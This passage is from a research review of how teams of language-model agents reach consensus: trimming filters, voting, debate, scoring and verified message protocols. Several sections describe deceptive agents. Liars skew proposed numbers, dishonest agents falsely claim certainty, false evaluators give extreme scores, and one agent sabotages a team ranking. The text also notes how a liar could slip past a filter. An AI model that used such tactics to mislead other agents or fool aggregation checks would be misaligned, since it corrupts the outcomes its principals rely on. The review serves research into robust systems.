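The rates without trimming are erratic because there were so few games, but the gain from trimming is too large and consistent to be due to chance. Giving agents more rounds did not have the same effect. With six or nine liars and no trimming, the agents almost always failed, whether they had 10, 20 or 30 rounds.

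A designer rarely knows the exact number of liars, so Anand and Pappas also had the software remove six numbers from each end of the list in games with four, two and no liars. The agents agreed in every game. Even with no liars, trimming raised the success rate from 60% to 100%, which suggests that much of its benefit doesn't come from countering lies. Removing twelve of about fifteen numbers leaves each agent with only two or three from the middle of the list, so the software makes most of the choice for the agents.

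The liars were also easy to defeat, which may be why trimming kept working with more than seven of them. Their prompts told them to push towards the top or bottom of the range, where the filter removes numbers, and they did not know about the filter. A liar could get past it by proposing a number in the middle of the honest ones. The liars also had to send everyone the same number, so the classical limit did not strictly apply here either.

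The classical proof depends on each new number lying between the numbers that remain after trimming. Trimming doesn't enforce this, because it only limits what an agent reads, and language models don't always stay within the range. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, measured how eight small open-weight models changed their confidence in a claim after hearing another agent's. Some moved away from the other agent's confidence. For example, an agent that is 60% sure might hear that another is 40% sure and become 70% sure. If agents can leave the range of opinions they have heard, their disagreement can grow, and convergence is no longer guaranteed. Software could prevent this by computing the next number, but then the agents would not be deciding anything.

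When agents hear only some of the others, trimming can also cut groups off from each other. If each member of two groups hears from at most *B* agents outside its own group, it may discard all their numbers as extreme, and the two groups may never agree. The classical condition prevents this by requiring that, after any *B* agents are removed, at least one of any two separate groups has a member that hears from at least *B* + 1 of the remaining agents outside its group. Anand and Pappas tested a densely connected network that meets this condition for up to four liars, but the agents usually agreed even without trimming, so the filter added little. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) adapts the same family of filters to agents' answers, using confidence scores computed by the receiving agent so that liars cannot inflate their own.

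### What is known about stronger models

Nobody appears to have repeated either number game with stronger models, so the low success rates may not apply to current models. *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (2026) tested models as recent as Claude Sonnet 4.6 with liars among the agents, but in its game agents choose between two actions rather than agreeing on a number, and a liar announces one action and takes the other.

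The closest test with current models does not include agents that lie. In *Measuring Consensus in AI Agent Networks*, Gao (2026) asked groups of agents to estimate how many workers three roles would need. The models were three versions each of GPT-5.6 and Claude 5.5. Each agent had one private fact, such as a change in demand, and the agents in each group exchanged estimates for ten rounds. Gao counted a group as agreeing if its members' final estimates for each role were within one worker of each other.

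Four agents agreed in 92.9% of runs when they explained their estimates, but in only 8.8% when they exchanged just numbers. In a harder task, six agents had to notice that two facts described the same contract and that another contract had been cancelled. They agreed in 41.7% of runs with explanations and 15.8% without. Claude Sonnet and Opus accounted for most of the successes, while the other four models rarely agreed.

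These rates are not directly comparable with those of Berdoz and colleagues, because Gao never asked the agents to agree. The agents knew that software would take the median of their estimates, so they had no need to converge. The difference between the two conditions is more informative. Agents with different facts have good reason to keep different estimates until they learn why the others disagree. In a game with arbitrary starting numbers, the agents have no facts behind their numbers to share, so giving reasons may help much less.

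Larger groups do not always have more trouble agreeing. ScienceAlert's *1000 AI agents started agreeing without anyone telling them to* describes research in which one agent at a time saw all the others' choices and then chose again. Most models tended to pick the more popular option, and the more capable ones could stay coordinated in groups of 1,000 or more. Taking turns probably made coordination easier, as it did for most models in DPBench.

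### When agents can talk only to their neighbours

In the main number games, every agent could receive messages from every other agent. *AgentsNet* (Grötschla, Müller and colleagues, 2025) tested networks of 4, 8 or 16 agents, none deliberately faulty, in which each agent could exchange messages only with its neighbours. In the consensus task, all agents had to give the same final answer, either 0 or 1. In the *leader election* task, exactly one agent had to answer yes when asked whether it was the leader.

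Information can travel only one link per round, so some decisions need at least *D* rounds, where *D* is the network's *diameter*, the number of links between the two agents furthest apart. Grötschla and colleagues allowed 2*D* + 1 rounds, enough for a message to cross the network and a reply to return. In a line of five agents, for example, *D* is 4, so the agents have nine rounds.

Leader election has a simple solution because every agent has a unique name. Each agent keeps passing on the alphabetically first name it has heard. In the line of five, the alphabetically first of all the names reaches everyone within four rounds, and the agent with that name becomes the leader. The table shows the share of networks in which each of a selection of models succeeded.

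| Model | Consensus | Leader election |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99% | 89% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 99% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 85% | 69% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 56% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 67% | 38% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 69% | 19% |

Consensus was much easier here than in Berdoz and colleagues' game, partly because there were only two possible answers. Copies of a model that all tend to answer 1 can succeed without reading each other's messages. Leader election requires one agent to answer differently from all the others, which is the same difficulty that copies of a model had in the dining philosophers problem.

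Grötschla and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.0 Flash in larger networks. Its success rate fell steadily as they added agents and was close to zero with 100 agents. In transcripts from several models, some teams agreed on a strategy too late to carry it out. In other teams, agents followed their own strategies without telling their neighbours. Agents usually believed what their neighbours told them, including mistakes about the shape of the network. This trust helped honest teams coordinate, but it would make it easy for a faulty agent to mislead them.

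Nobody seems to have repeated these tests with the strongest current models. Orogat, Rostam and Mansour (2026), in *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance*, ran the tasks with a single model on different kinds of network, with up to 100 agents. Only fully connected networks reached consensus consistently. They always took three rounds, but that is just the limit of 2*D* + 1 for a network where all agents are one link apart.

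In the consensus task, a fully connected network of 100 agents used about 2.6 million tokens despite its 4,950 links, while a sparser network that needed fifteen rounds used 10.7 million. Orogat and colleagues conclude that the structure of the network matters more for coordination than the intelligence of the agents. Their experiment can't establish this, because it used only one model for these tasks and ran each setup once. In AgentsNet, success rates in leader election ranged from 19% to 100% across different models on the same networks.

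### What agents know about each other

Leader election also depends on what agents know about their peers. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) had groups of 9 to 25 agents elect a leader by voting. The groups combined recent open-weight models from up to five families, such as Gemma and Qwen. In each round, every agent voted and sent a message to two others of its choice. To win, a candidate needed at least three-quarters of the votes within 20 rounds.

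When the researchers told the agents which model family each belonged to, the agents tended to side with those that shared their label. Elections took about 1.4 times as many rounds and 1.8 times as many tokens. Across this game and a second one, in which agents had to agree on whom to remove, the average success rate fell from 96% to 81%. Similar factions formed when the labels were false or just the names of colours, so the labels caused the factions, not a similarity between the models. Like the warning about liars, the labels were information that the agents did not need and that made agreement harder.

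### Stubborn agents in large networks

A faulty agent can influence a group without lying, by refusing to change its answer. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated populations of 1,000 to 100,000 agents that met in pairs and tried to agree on one of two words. Each agent remembered its last five meetings. The researchers used response patterns recorded from four older models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, instead of running a language model for every agent.

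Sparse networks took up to twelve times as long to settle on a word as populations in which anyone could meet anyone. Once a population of 10,000 had settled, the researchers added agents that always used the other word and measured how many it took to change the outcome. In the most uneven type of network, where a few agents have many connections, changing the outcome took a median of 16% of the population when these agents were in random positions, 3% when they held the best-connected positions and 35% when they held the least-connected ones.

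The first two shares are well below the one-third limit in the Byzantine agreement problem, but that limit applies to groups that follow an algorithm designed to resist faulty members. These agents were only trying to match whichever agent they met.

Dhayalkar, by contrast, finds that network structure explains hardly any of the variation in where a population's opinion ends up. The two studies measure different things. Dhayalkar's agents judged whether claims were true, and each model's own bias pushed their opinions in one direction whatever the network. Passaro and colleagues mainly found that the network affected how quickly agents agreed and how easily a minority could overturn the result, and in their study, too, it rarely changed which word won.

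## Agreeing on an answer when the proposals differ in quality

When a team of agents has to answer a question rather than just settle on an arbitrary number, it can agree and still be wrong. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of three agents that have to continue a sequence of prime numbers. Two make arithmetic mistakes and answer 17, so a majority vote would choose 17 over the third agent's correct answer, 13.

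Counting votes is also harder when agents answer in their own words. "Two hours" and "120 minutes" are the same answer, but a program that compares text treats them as different. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a free-form test in which no two of the three sampled answers matched on between 23% and 58% of the questions. With one Llama model, debate seemed 11.2 percentage points better than voting when the researchers counted such questions as failures of the vote, but 2 points worse when they used the first sample's answer instead.

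### A leader proposes and the others vote

In some protocols for language models, a leader proposes an answer and followers vote on it. *A Weighted Byzantine Fault Tolerance Consensus Driven Trusted Multiple Large Language Models* (2025), for example, describes one that weights each model's vote by the quality of the model's earlier answers and by its trustworthiness.

Jo and Park (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, point out that faulty leaders can delay agreement in leader-based protocols. If a faulty leader proposes nonsense, the followers reject it and start again under a new leader. Three faulty leaders in a row lead to three failed rounds, or nine if each leader gets three attempts, and every round requires slow calls to language models.

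A team can also accept a leader's mediocre answer when other agents have better ones. Suppose seven agents have answers of different quality, the leader's is the fourth best, and each follower votes for the leader's answer if that answer is better than its own. The leader and the three agents with worse answers form a majority, so the team accepts the fourth-best answer.

### Scoring all the answers at once

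Jo and Park's own system, DecentLLMs, has no leader. It divides the agents into workers and evaluators. Every worker answers the question independently and sends its answer to all the evaluators. Each evaluator gives every answer a score from 0 to 20 for each of five faults: contradicting known facts, inventing facts, departing from the instructions, departing from the context, and faulty logic. Higher scores mean better answers. The evaluators then exchange their scores, combine them with a fixed formula and choose the answer with the highest result.

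Ordinary software handles the agreement. A broadcast protocol ensures that all honest evaluators receive the same answers and scores, even if a faulty agent tries to send them different versions. The evaluators apply the same formula to the same data, so they choose the same answer without a vote. Because agents sign their messages and the network has a known maximum delay, DecentLLMs needs only an honest majority in each group, not the two-thirds that unsigned messages require.

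The formula has to limit the influence of dishonest evaluators. Suppose four honest evaluators and one dishonest one each give two answers a score out of 100.

| | Honest scores | False score | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 80, 82, 78, 81 | 0 | 64.2 | 80 |
| Poor answer | 70, 72, 68, 71 | 100 | 76.2 | 71 |

Choosing by the mean would select the poor answer, but choosing by the median, the middle score, still selects the good one. If the false evaluator had given the good answer 100 instead of 0, that answer's median would have risen only from 80 to 81.

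Each evaluation in DecentLLMs consists of five scores, so the system treats it as a point in five-dimensional space and computes the *geometric median*. This is the point *z* with the smallest total distance to all the evaluators' points *A*₁, …, *Aₙ*:

*z* = argmin Σₖ ‖*z* − *Aₖ*‖

With only one score per evaluation, this would be the ordinary median. Each evaluator pulls the result towards its own point with the same strength, however far away that point is, so a dishonest evaluator gains very little by giving extreme scores. In a mean, the pull grows with the distance. Jo and Park do not explain how they turn the resulting point into a single score, but they probably add up its five coordinates.

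### How well DecentLLMs worked

Jo and Park used 100 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test. Up to nine workers ran on small open-weight models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. The eight evaluators used mostly stronger models, including Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3. DecentLLMs answered 71 questions correctly, compared with 64 for a leader that needed two-thirds of the votes and 50 for one that needed a simple majority.

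However, these leaders were hypothetical. Jo and Park assumed that the leader always proposed the worst answer that could still win, which is the fourth or fifth best when there are nine workers. A real leader would often propose a better one. The paper also does not compare DecentLLMs with a simple vote among the workers, or report how many questions each evaluator could have answered correctly on its own, which for some might well have been more than 71.

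DecentLLMs took about 221 seconds to reach a decision, regardless of how many agents were faulty. The simulated delay for the leader-based approach grew almost in proportion to the number of faulty agents, because Jo and Park assumed that every faulty agent would become leader before any honest one. If the team picked each leader at random and a third of the agents were faulty, it would go through an average of only 0.5 faulty leaders per question before picking an honest one.

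To test DecentLLMs against false evaluators, the researchers used one question, nine honest workers and one faulty worker, whose answer contained advertisements and altered numbers. They kept the eight honest evaluators and added up to seven false ones, which gave the faulty answer full marks and all the others zero. DecentLLMs chose an honest worker's answer with up to six false evaluators, but the faulty answer with seven. According to the scores in the paper, a plain mean would have done almost as well, withstanding five false evaluators, because the honest ones rated the faulty answer so low.

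The honest evaluators also made mistakes. On the same question, a wrong answer from an honest worker received a combined score of 83.0, higher than two of the five correct answers, one of which got only 55.6. No formula for combining scores can correct an error that most evaluators share. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* adds that the method becomes fragile when honest evaluators' scores vary widely. Scoring should be most useful for essays or designs, where no two answers match and software cannot easily count votes, but Jo and Park tested it only on multiple-choice questions.

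### Giving confident agents more weight

Another way to find the best answer is to consider how sure each agent is. In *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025), an agent first adopts the answer of a more confident neighbour. The team then chooses the answer whose supporters are most confident on average, and the number of supporters matters only in a tie. If one agent is 95% sure of 13 and two others are 80% sure of 17, the team answers 13.

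The researchers measured confidence by asking the agent or by training a small classifier to predict from the model's internal activations whether its answer was right. In the hardest test, six of seven agents were faulty. When every agent could communicate with every other, using stated confidence raised the agents' average accuracy on school mathematics from 70% to 90%, and using the classifier raised it from 14% to 100%. On questions testing whether a model responds appropriately to safety-related requests, stated confidence raised accuracy only from 26% to 30%, while accuracy with the classifier again reached 100%.

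These results do not overturn the classical limit of one-third faulty agents, because the six "faulty" agents were weaker models that followed the protocol and did not try to deceive. Zheng, Chen and colleagues also used only ten questions per task, chosen because strong models tended to answer them correctly and weak models did not.

A dishonest agent can exploit stated confidence by always claiming to be certain. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* tested this on competition mathematics with four honest agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and three dishonest ones. Each honest agent solved every problem on its own, but under the confidence rule their accuracy fell to 10%. It was 93% when agents scored each other's answers, discarded the worst and revised their own. Even that was worse than a simple vote without communication, which the four honest agents would have won on every problem.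 Stated confidence has helped only when agents report it honestly, and even then not on every task.

### Stopping once enough agents agree

Teams that discuss their answers also have to decide when to stop. Many systems run a fixed number of rounds and wait for every agent to finish each one. When Ruan and colleagues measured three models, the slowest took 11 to 64 times as long per round as the fastest, depending on the task.

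The Aegean protocol ends the discussion once enough agents have given the same answer for enough consecutive rounds, by default two of three agents for two rounds. In the prime-number example, suppose the first answers are 17, 17 and 13. The agents read each other's reasoning, one notices its mistake, and the next answers are 13, 17 and 13. The majority has changed, so the count starts again. If at least two agents answer 13 in the third round, Aegean accepts it and cancels any agent still working.

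Aegean was 1.2 to 20 times as fast as a system that waited for every agent, and its accuracy was at most 2.5 percentage points lower. The largest speedups came on heavily loaded servers. With GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the average time fell from 49 to 8 seconds for school mathematics problems and from 544 to 199 seconds for olympiad problems.

Requiring a majority and requiring it to last more than one round both improved Aegean's accuracy. On school mathematics, accuracy was 85% when Aegean accepted a majority after a single round and about 98% when the majority had to last at least two rounds. On olympiad problems with five agents, accepting the first answer produced almost no correct results, while requiring a majority of three raised accuracy to about 43%. Waiting for all five agents took 26% longer than waiting for three and did not improve accuracy.

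Ruan and colleagues prove that answers never get worse from one round to the next, but the proof assumes that an agent that reads several solutions always produces one at least as good as the best of them. Their own data are evidence against this assumption. On a set of competition problems, DeepSeek-R1 solved 70% and a small Llama model solved 3%. After reading DeepSeek's solutions, the Llama model solved 54%, less than the 70% it would have solved by copying them. The proof covers agents that stop responding but not agents that lie. When a discussion among honest agents is worth having, Aegean is a good way to shorten it.

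### Debate against a simple vote

In a typical debate, agents answer independently, read each other's answers, revise their own for a few rounds, and then vote. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared this with a vote on the first answers. The table gives the average accuracy on seven benchmarks, with five agents per team.

| Model | Single agent | Best form of debate | Vote without debate |
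|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.1% | 73.8% | 76.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0% | 69.9% | 72.4% |

Longer debates usually did worse than short ones. Debate won on some benchmarks, such as medical questions with the Qwen model, but most of its advantage over a single agent came from having several answers to choose from.

Choi and colleagues explain this with a simple model. Each agent's belief is represented by an urn of balls, each labelled with an answer. To answer, the agent draws a ball and puts it back. After each round, it adds one ball for every answer the team gave. If five agents each start with three balls for the right answer and two for a wrong one, each is right 60% of the time. On average, three of their five answers are right, so after one round each urn contains an average of six right balls out of ten, still 60%. A particular debate can move the agents towards the truth or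 away from it, but the expected belief stays the same. A process with this property is called a *martingale*.

Voting raises accuracy in this model. If five agents are each right 60% of the time and answer independently, the majority is right 68% of the time. After one round of debate, this drops to about 67%, because all five urns have shifted in the same direction, making the agents more likely to make the same mistake.

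The urn model leaves out the arguments agents give for their answers, so it doesn't rule out a good argument persuading them. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts this model with a theory in which agents' answers depend on underlying concepts and debate can, under certain conditions, improve on the initial vote.

Recent experiments still find that debate has little benefit over voting when both generate the same number of answers. Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, tested 23 small open-weight models. Three agents debating for three rounds averaged 84.4%, and a vote among nine independent answers averaged 84.8%. Debate used 3.4 times as many tokens because the agents had to read each other's answers. In teams of different models, nearly all of debate's benefit came from the first exchange. These teams overturned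 64% of wrong initial majorities, so arguments evidently persuade agents, but the teams still scored a point less than a vote among nine answers from the same models.

Some of the gain from debate may come from agents taking a second look at the question. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), agents that revised their own answers without seeing anyone else's did at least as well as debaters on a set of difficult academic questions, for all three models tested. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) found debate slightly ahead of voting on average, but many of the individual wins and losses cancelled out. A simple vote is the better default when copies of one model are answering questions that have short, definite answers.

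Debating teams also need a rule for reaching a decision. *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) compared four kinds of vote with three levels of required agreement, in teams of three Llama 3 8B agents. Requiring agreement worked slightly better on knowledge questions, by 1.3 to 4.9 percentage points. Voting worked much better on two of three reasoning tasks, including murder mysteries, where it scored 54.8% and requiring agreement scored 28.4%.

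However, the voting teams had to discuss for three rounds first, while the other teams agreed after 1.4 rounds on average. The results on reasoning tasks may therefore reflect the harm of agreeing too quickly more than the benefit of voting. Approval voting, in which agents could approve any number of answers, ended without a decision 59% of the time, often because the agents approved every answer.

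### When one agent knows more than the others

A simple vote gives every agent the same weight, even if one is much better informed. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of four models with very different abilities, drawn from a list that ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each team discussed a question for four rounds and then voted. In some runs, the researchers told the team which agent had the most expertise on that question. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on 100 questions from each benchmark.

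| Benchmark | Vote only | Discussion | Discussion, expert named | Best single model | At least one model right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 83.0 | 86.0 | 86.0 | 86.5 | 91.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 73.0 | 76.0 | 83.0 | 78.0 | 88.8 |
| SimpleQA | 44.0 | 51.0 | 60.0 | 52.0 | 62.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 14.0 | 28.0 | 36.0 | 29.0 | 47.5 |
| MATH-500 | 61.0 | 63.0 | 75.0 | 73.5 | 79.0 |

Pappu and colleagues conclude that teams fall 6.3% to 41.1% short of their best member. In these figures, the "best member" is whichever model was right on each question, which nobody could know in advance. Compared with the best single model, the teams were at most two points behind on four benchmarks but more than ten points behind on MATH-500.

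Discussion beat a simple vote on all five benchmarks, the opposite of what Choi and colleagues found on average. This is probably because the weak models could outvote the strong ones unless the strong models' arguments changed their answers first. Discussion also used more computation than the vote, which may account for some of the difference.

The stronger evidence against seeking consensus comes from tasks that psychologists use to study human teams. In one, a crew has crashed on the Moon and must rank 15 items by their importance for survival. The researchers gave one agent information based on NASA's expert ranking and measured how far the team's ranking differed from NASA's. The team's error was 79% larger than the expert agent's. Telling the team who the expert was did not help (the error was 82% larger), whereas human teams usually match their expert once they know who it is. These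 tests used two older models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini.

The transcripts suggest that the agents compromised too readily. In one discussion, the expert opposed moving a heating unit up the list because the crew would be on the sunlit side of the Moon and their spacesuits already controlled temperature. Another agent called these valid points and then proposed eighth place as a compromise. Teams that compromised more made larger errors (r = 0.55). Teams of eight did worse relative to their expert than teams of two or four.

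Compromise also had an advantage, because the results barely suffered when the researchers told one agent to sabotage the ranking. The others probably diluted its suggestions as they had diluted the expert's. Taking the median has a similar weakness to compromise. If five evaluators score an answer 80, 82, 78, 81 and 0, the median is 80 whether the last evaluator is lying or is the only one that has found a fatal error.

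## Fixing the order of messages before the agents run

In most of the debates and votes above, software decided when each agent spoke. Researchers wrote that software separately for each experiment, and testing can easily miss mistakes such as an agent waiting for a message nobody will send. *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (Bollig, Függer and Nowak, 2026) presents a way to rule out such mistakes. A developer describes who sends what to whom, and software turns the description into a separate program for each agent, in which the language model only fills in the content.

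The method builds on *message sequence charts*, a standard notation from telecommunications. Each participant has a vertical line, called a lifeline, that shows its actions from top to bottom. Arrows between lifelines represent messages. Two steps have a fixed order only if they are on the same lifeline or a chain of messages connects them, so agents that do not depend on each other can work at the same time.

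A chart shows a single run. To describe all possible runs, Bollig and colleagues use a small programming language with messages, actions, conditions and loops. An action can be a model call, a tool call or a decision by a person, and the language specifies only the types of data each action takes and returns. Every condition and loop has an owner, the one agent that decides which branch to take or whether to repeat the loop.

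### Two models and one diagnosis

In the paper's medical example, a user sends patient notes and a suspected diagnosis, such as sepsis, to two models. Each assesses the notes before seeing the other's verdict. Model 2 then sends its verdict to model 1, which compares it with its own. If the verdicts differ, the models exchange verdicts and reasons, reconsider, and compare again, until they agree or reach a maximum number of rounds. Model 1 then sends the user the agreed verdict, or "unknown" if there is none.

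The table shows how one round of this loop becomes two local programs, a step known as *projection*.

| Global description | Program for model 1 | Program for model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 decides whether to continue | Decide, then send "continue" or "stop" | Wait for "continue" or "stop" |
| Model 1 sends its verdict and reasons | Send | Receive |
| Model 2 sends its verdict and reasons | Receive | Send |
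| Both models reconsider | Reconsider | Reconsider |
| Model 2 sends its new verdict | Receive | Send |
| Model 1 compares the verdicts and counts the round | Compare and count | – |

Each agent gets its own steps in their original order. The only addition is the control message in the first row, which goes to every agent that takes part in the loop. The user takes no part in the loop, so the user's program waits for the result.

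Model 2 needs the control message because it can't work out for itself whether the loop has ended. Suppose model 1 diagnoses sepsis and model 2 does not. After they exchange reasons, model 1 keeps its verdict and model 2 changes to sepsis. Model 1 receives the new verdict, which matches its own, and stops. Model 2 doesn't receive model 1's latest verdict, so it can't determine whether they agree. Without the control message, it might start another round and wait forever for a reply. Sending the new verdicts in both directions would help only if both models always drew the same conclusion from them. Letting model 1 alone decide prevents them from disagreeing about whether the loop has ended.

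### Why the agents cannot deadlock

Projected programs can't get stuck as the dining philosophers did, because some agent can always carry out the earliest unfinished step in the global description. The agent responsible for that step has finished all its own earlier steps, since its program lists them in the same order. If the step is an action or a send, the agent can carry it out immediately. If it is a receive, the matching send comes earlier in the description, so the message has already been sent.

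This argument is simplified, and Bollig and colleagues' full proof also covers branches and agents that have moved on to the next part of a workflow while others are still in the previous one. They proved that any partial run can continue to a complete one, and that complete runs follow the global description once the control messages are removed. They checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. Projection works for every description that passes the type checks, so developers don't have to test whether a particular description is safe.

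The proof assumes that messages between any two agents arrive in the order they were sent, that every action returns a result and that every loop ends. A model call that never returns would therefore block any agent waiting for its output, and Bollig and colleagues leave timeouts to future work. The proof also does not examine the ordinary counter that limits the number of rounds in the medical example.

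The proof doesn't cover the content of the messages. The two models could agree on the wrong diagnosis, or each could persuade the other, so that they swap verdicts every round until the limit. The paper reports no test of how accurate the diagnoses are. Type checks ensure that text arrives where the receiving agent expects text, but not that the agent understands it as the sender meant it. The guarantee also doesn't cover shared state. Agents that lock files during their actions can still deadlock over the files, and agents that edit the same file can still overwrite each other's work.

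A workflow can also be free of deadlock but run its steps in the wrong order. In another of the paper's examples, a planning agent sends a plan to a human reviewer and then straight to an agent that executes it. The review affects only the final summary, so the executing agent may finish before the reviewer has read the plan. That might be fine if the plan is to draft a report, but not if it is to delete a database. To require approval, the developer must make execution depend on the reviewer's answer, and projection then preserves that order.

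### Treating coordination as a separate layer

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov also separate coordination from what individual agents do, but they want to use this to predict how a team will fail. Their specification has seven parts: the agents and the form of their inputs and outputs, who may send messages to whom, who makes each decision, when agents act, how the system combines their outputs, when it stops, and how it handles failures. Bollig and colleagues' language can express most of this, but it has no rule yet for an agent that fails to respond.

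To isolate the effect of coordination, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov ran Claude Opus 4.6 in five team structures on the same 100 questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events. All agents had the same tools and basic prompt, and only the instructions for their roles differed. Web search was off. The researchers measured accuracy with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Lower is better, and a forecaster that always answers 50% scores 0.25. The score has three components:

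Brier score = uncertainty + calibration error − resolution

Uncertainty depends only on the questions. Calibration error is high if, for example, events forecast at 80% happen only half the time. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate events that happen from those that don't.

| Structure | Brier score | Calibration error | Resolution | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research, analysis and forecast in sequence | 0.153 | 0.013 | 0.109 | $0.36 |
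| Independent forecasts, combined | 0.159 | 0.020 | 0.110 | $0.10 |
| Planner with specialists | 0.162 | 0.025 | 0.112 | $0.31 |
| Debate | 0.170 | 0.020 | 0.100 | $0.23 |
| Discussion until agreement | 0.181 | 0.026 | 0.094 | $0.10 |

No team beat the last market price from more than 24 hours before each outcome, which scored 0.152, even though the agents could see that price. None of the differences between teams was statistically significant in the paired tests. The clearest sign of a difference was that discussion until agreement did worst, and Nechepurenko and Shuvalov estimate that confirming this would take about 500 questions. On one question about oil prices, where the answer was yes, the sequential team gave a probability of 85% and the independent agents 58%, while the debaters ended at 12% and the agents that had to agree at 15%.

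Independent forecasts scored slightly better than debate or a planner with specialists. They cost less than half as much as debate and about a third as much as the planner with specialists.

The researchers had predicted the pattern of errors for each structure and count three of their five predictions as correct, which seems generous. They expected a planner with specialists to have low calibration error, but it had the second highest. For discussion until agreement, they correctly predicted low resolution, but they also expected very low calibration error "relative to the convergence point", and the measured error was the highest of all. The experiment also can't fully separate the effect of structure from other influences, because the role instructions changed with the structure and the sequential team used 3.6 times as many tokens as the independent one. All five structures were fixed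 in advance, so the results don't show whether fixing the structure is better than letting agents organise themselves.

### What A2A and MCP guarantee

Developers often connect agents from different companies through a published standard such as Agent2Agent (A2A), which governs how one agent delegates work to another. Google released A2A in April 2025, and version 1.0 followed in March 2026 (Ghumare, *A2A v1.0*, 2026). The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools and data. *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that developers download MCP's software kits more than 400 million times a month.

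A2A organises work into tasks, each with a state such as "working", "input required" or "completed". An agent must deliver updates about a task in the order it generated them, and all clients following the task through open connections must receive the same updates in the same order. A finished task accepts no further messages, so any follow-up becomes a new task. A2A's *Life of a Task* notes that several follow-ups can run in parallel.

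These rules cover each task separately. If one client asks an agent to set a service to ten copies and another asks it to add two, A2A's core operations do not determine which request goes first. They include no locks or conflict checks, and a request to cancel a task may fail. A2A is designed to hide each agent's tools and memory from the others, so a client has no general way to find out that two tasks will change the same thing.

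A2A's delivery guarantees are weaker than Bollig and colleagues' method requires. A2A can send updates to a web address that the client provides, but the same update may arrive twice. Agents can detect repeated requests but aren't required to, and a client that loses its connection can miss status messages. The specification therefore warns against relying on messages for critical information. Bollig and colleagues' own software, ZipperGen, uses a separate queue for each pair of agents and direction, and can save messages and results in a database so that an interrupted workflow can resume. A developer who wanted to run projected programs over A2A would have to add similar safeguards, such as numbering the messages and ignoring repeats. The developer would also have to arrange for tasks to be saved, because the standard software kit keeps them in memory by default and loses them when the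 program restarts, as Ghumare points out.

MCP has moved further away from managing state. The core protocol in its July 2026 version is stateless, so it doesn't keep a session between requests. Long-running tasks are now an optional extension. A server can return a reference to a task, and the client then checks the task's status periodically, according to the Model Context Protocol changelog (2026). As in A2A, a finished task can't change state, Daniel Vaughan (2026) notes. But the extension has dropped the command for listing tasks, which A2A recently added, so a client has to keep its own task references.

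Repeated requests are a particular risk in MCP. If a tool needs a person's confirmation partway through, the client collects the answer and sends the original request again with the answer attached. TinyFish's *The Protocol Learned to Stop and Ask* cites guidance from the US National Security Agency that MCP itself does not enforce *idempotency*, the property that repeating a request has no further effect. A payment tool therefore has to make sure it doesn't pay twice. If two agents change the same record through MCP, the tool or the database behind it also has to detect the conflict.

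### When nobody can plan the work in advance

The main objection to fixing the order of messages is that large tasks are too unpredictable to plan that way. Cursor's engineers considered a fixed plan too rigid for building a browser. In a follow-up experiment by Mieczkowski and colleagues, teams with a fixed plan did badly at debugging.

A fixed order of messages can still leave open what the models will conclude and how many rounds they will need, as the medical workflow does. A similar workflow could have one agent find a bug, a second repair it and a third run the tests, repeating these steps until all the tests pass. But the developer still has to know in advance which agents will take part and which kinds of step they may need.

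Bollig and colleagues also let a language model write the workflow during the run. The model writes one global description, software checks it, and projection gives the same guarantee as it does when a person writes the description. If the model wrote a separate program for each agent, it would have to match every send with a receive in every branch.

They tested this on a small arithmetic problem, (2 − 4) × (2 + 3) + 3/(3 − *x*), which the model had to split among three calculator agents. When *x* = 3, the last term divides by zero, and the whole result had to be 0. Each model had ten runs, five with *x* = 2 and five with *x* = 3, and up to eight attempts per run to write a valid workflow.

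| Model | Valid at first attempt | Valid within eight attempts | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| GPT-4o | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B and 14B (each) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All 28 valid workflows ran to the end, but six returned the wrong number. In those six, the models had applied the zero rule only to the division, which gives −10. GPT-4.1 wrote a valid workflow every time but still made this mistake in four of its five runs with *x* = 3. The checks caught errors in a workflow's form but could not detect that it solved the wrong problem.

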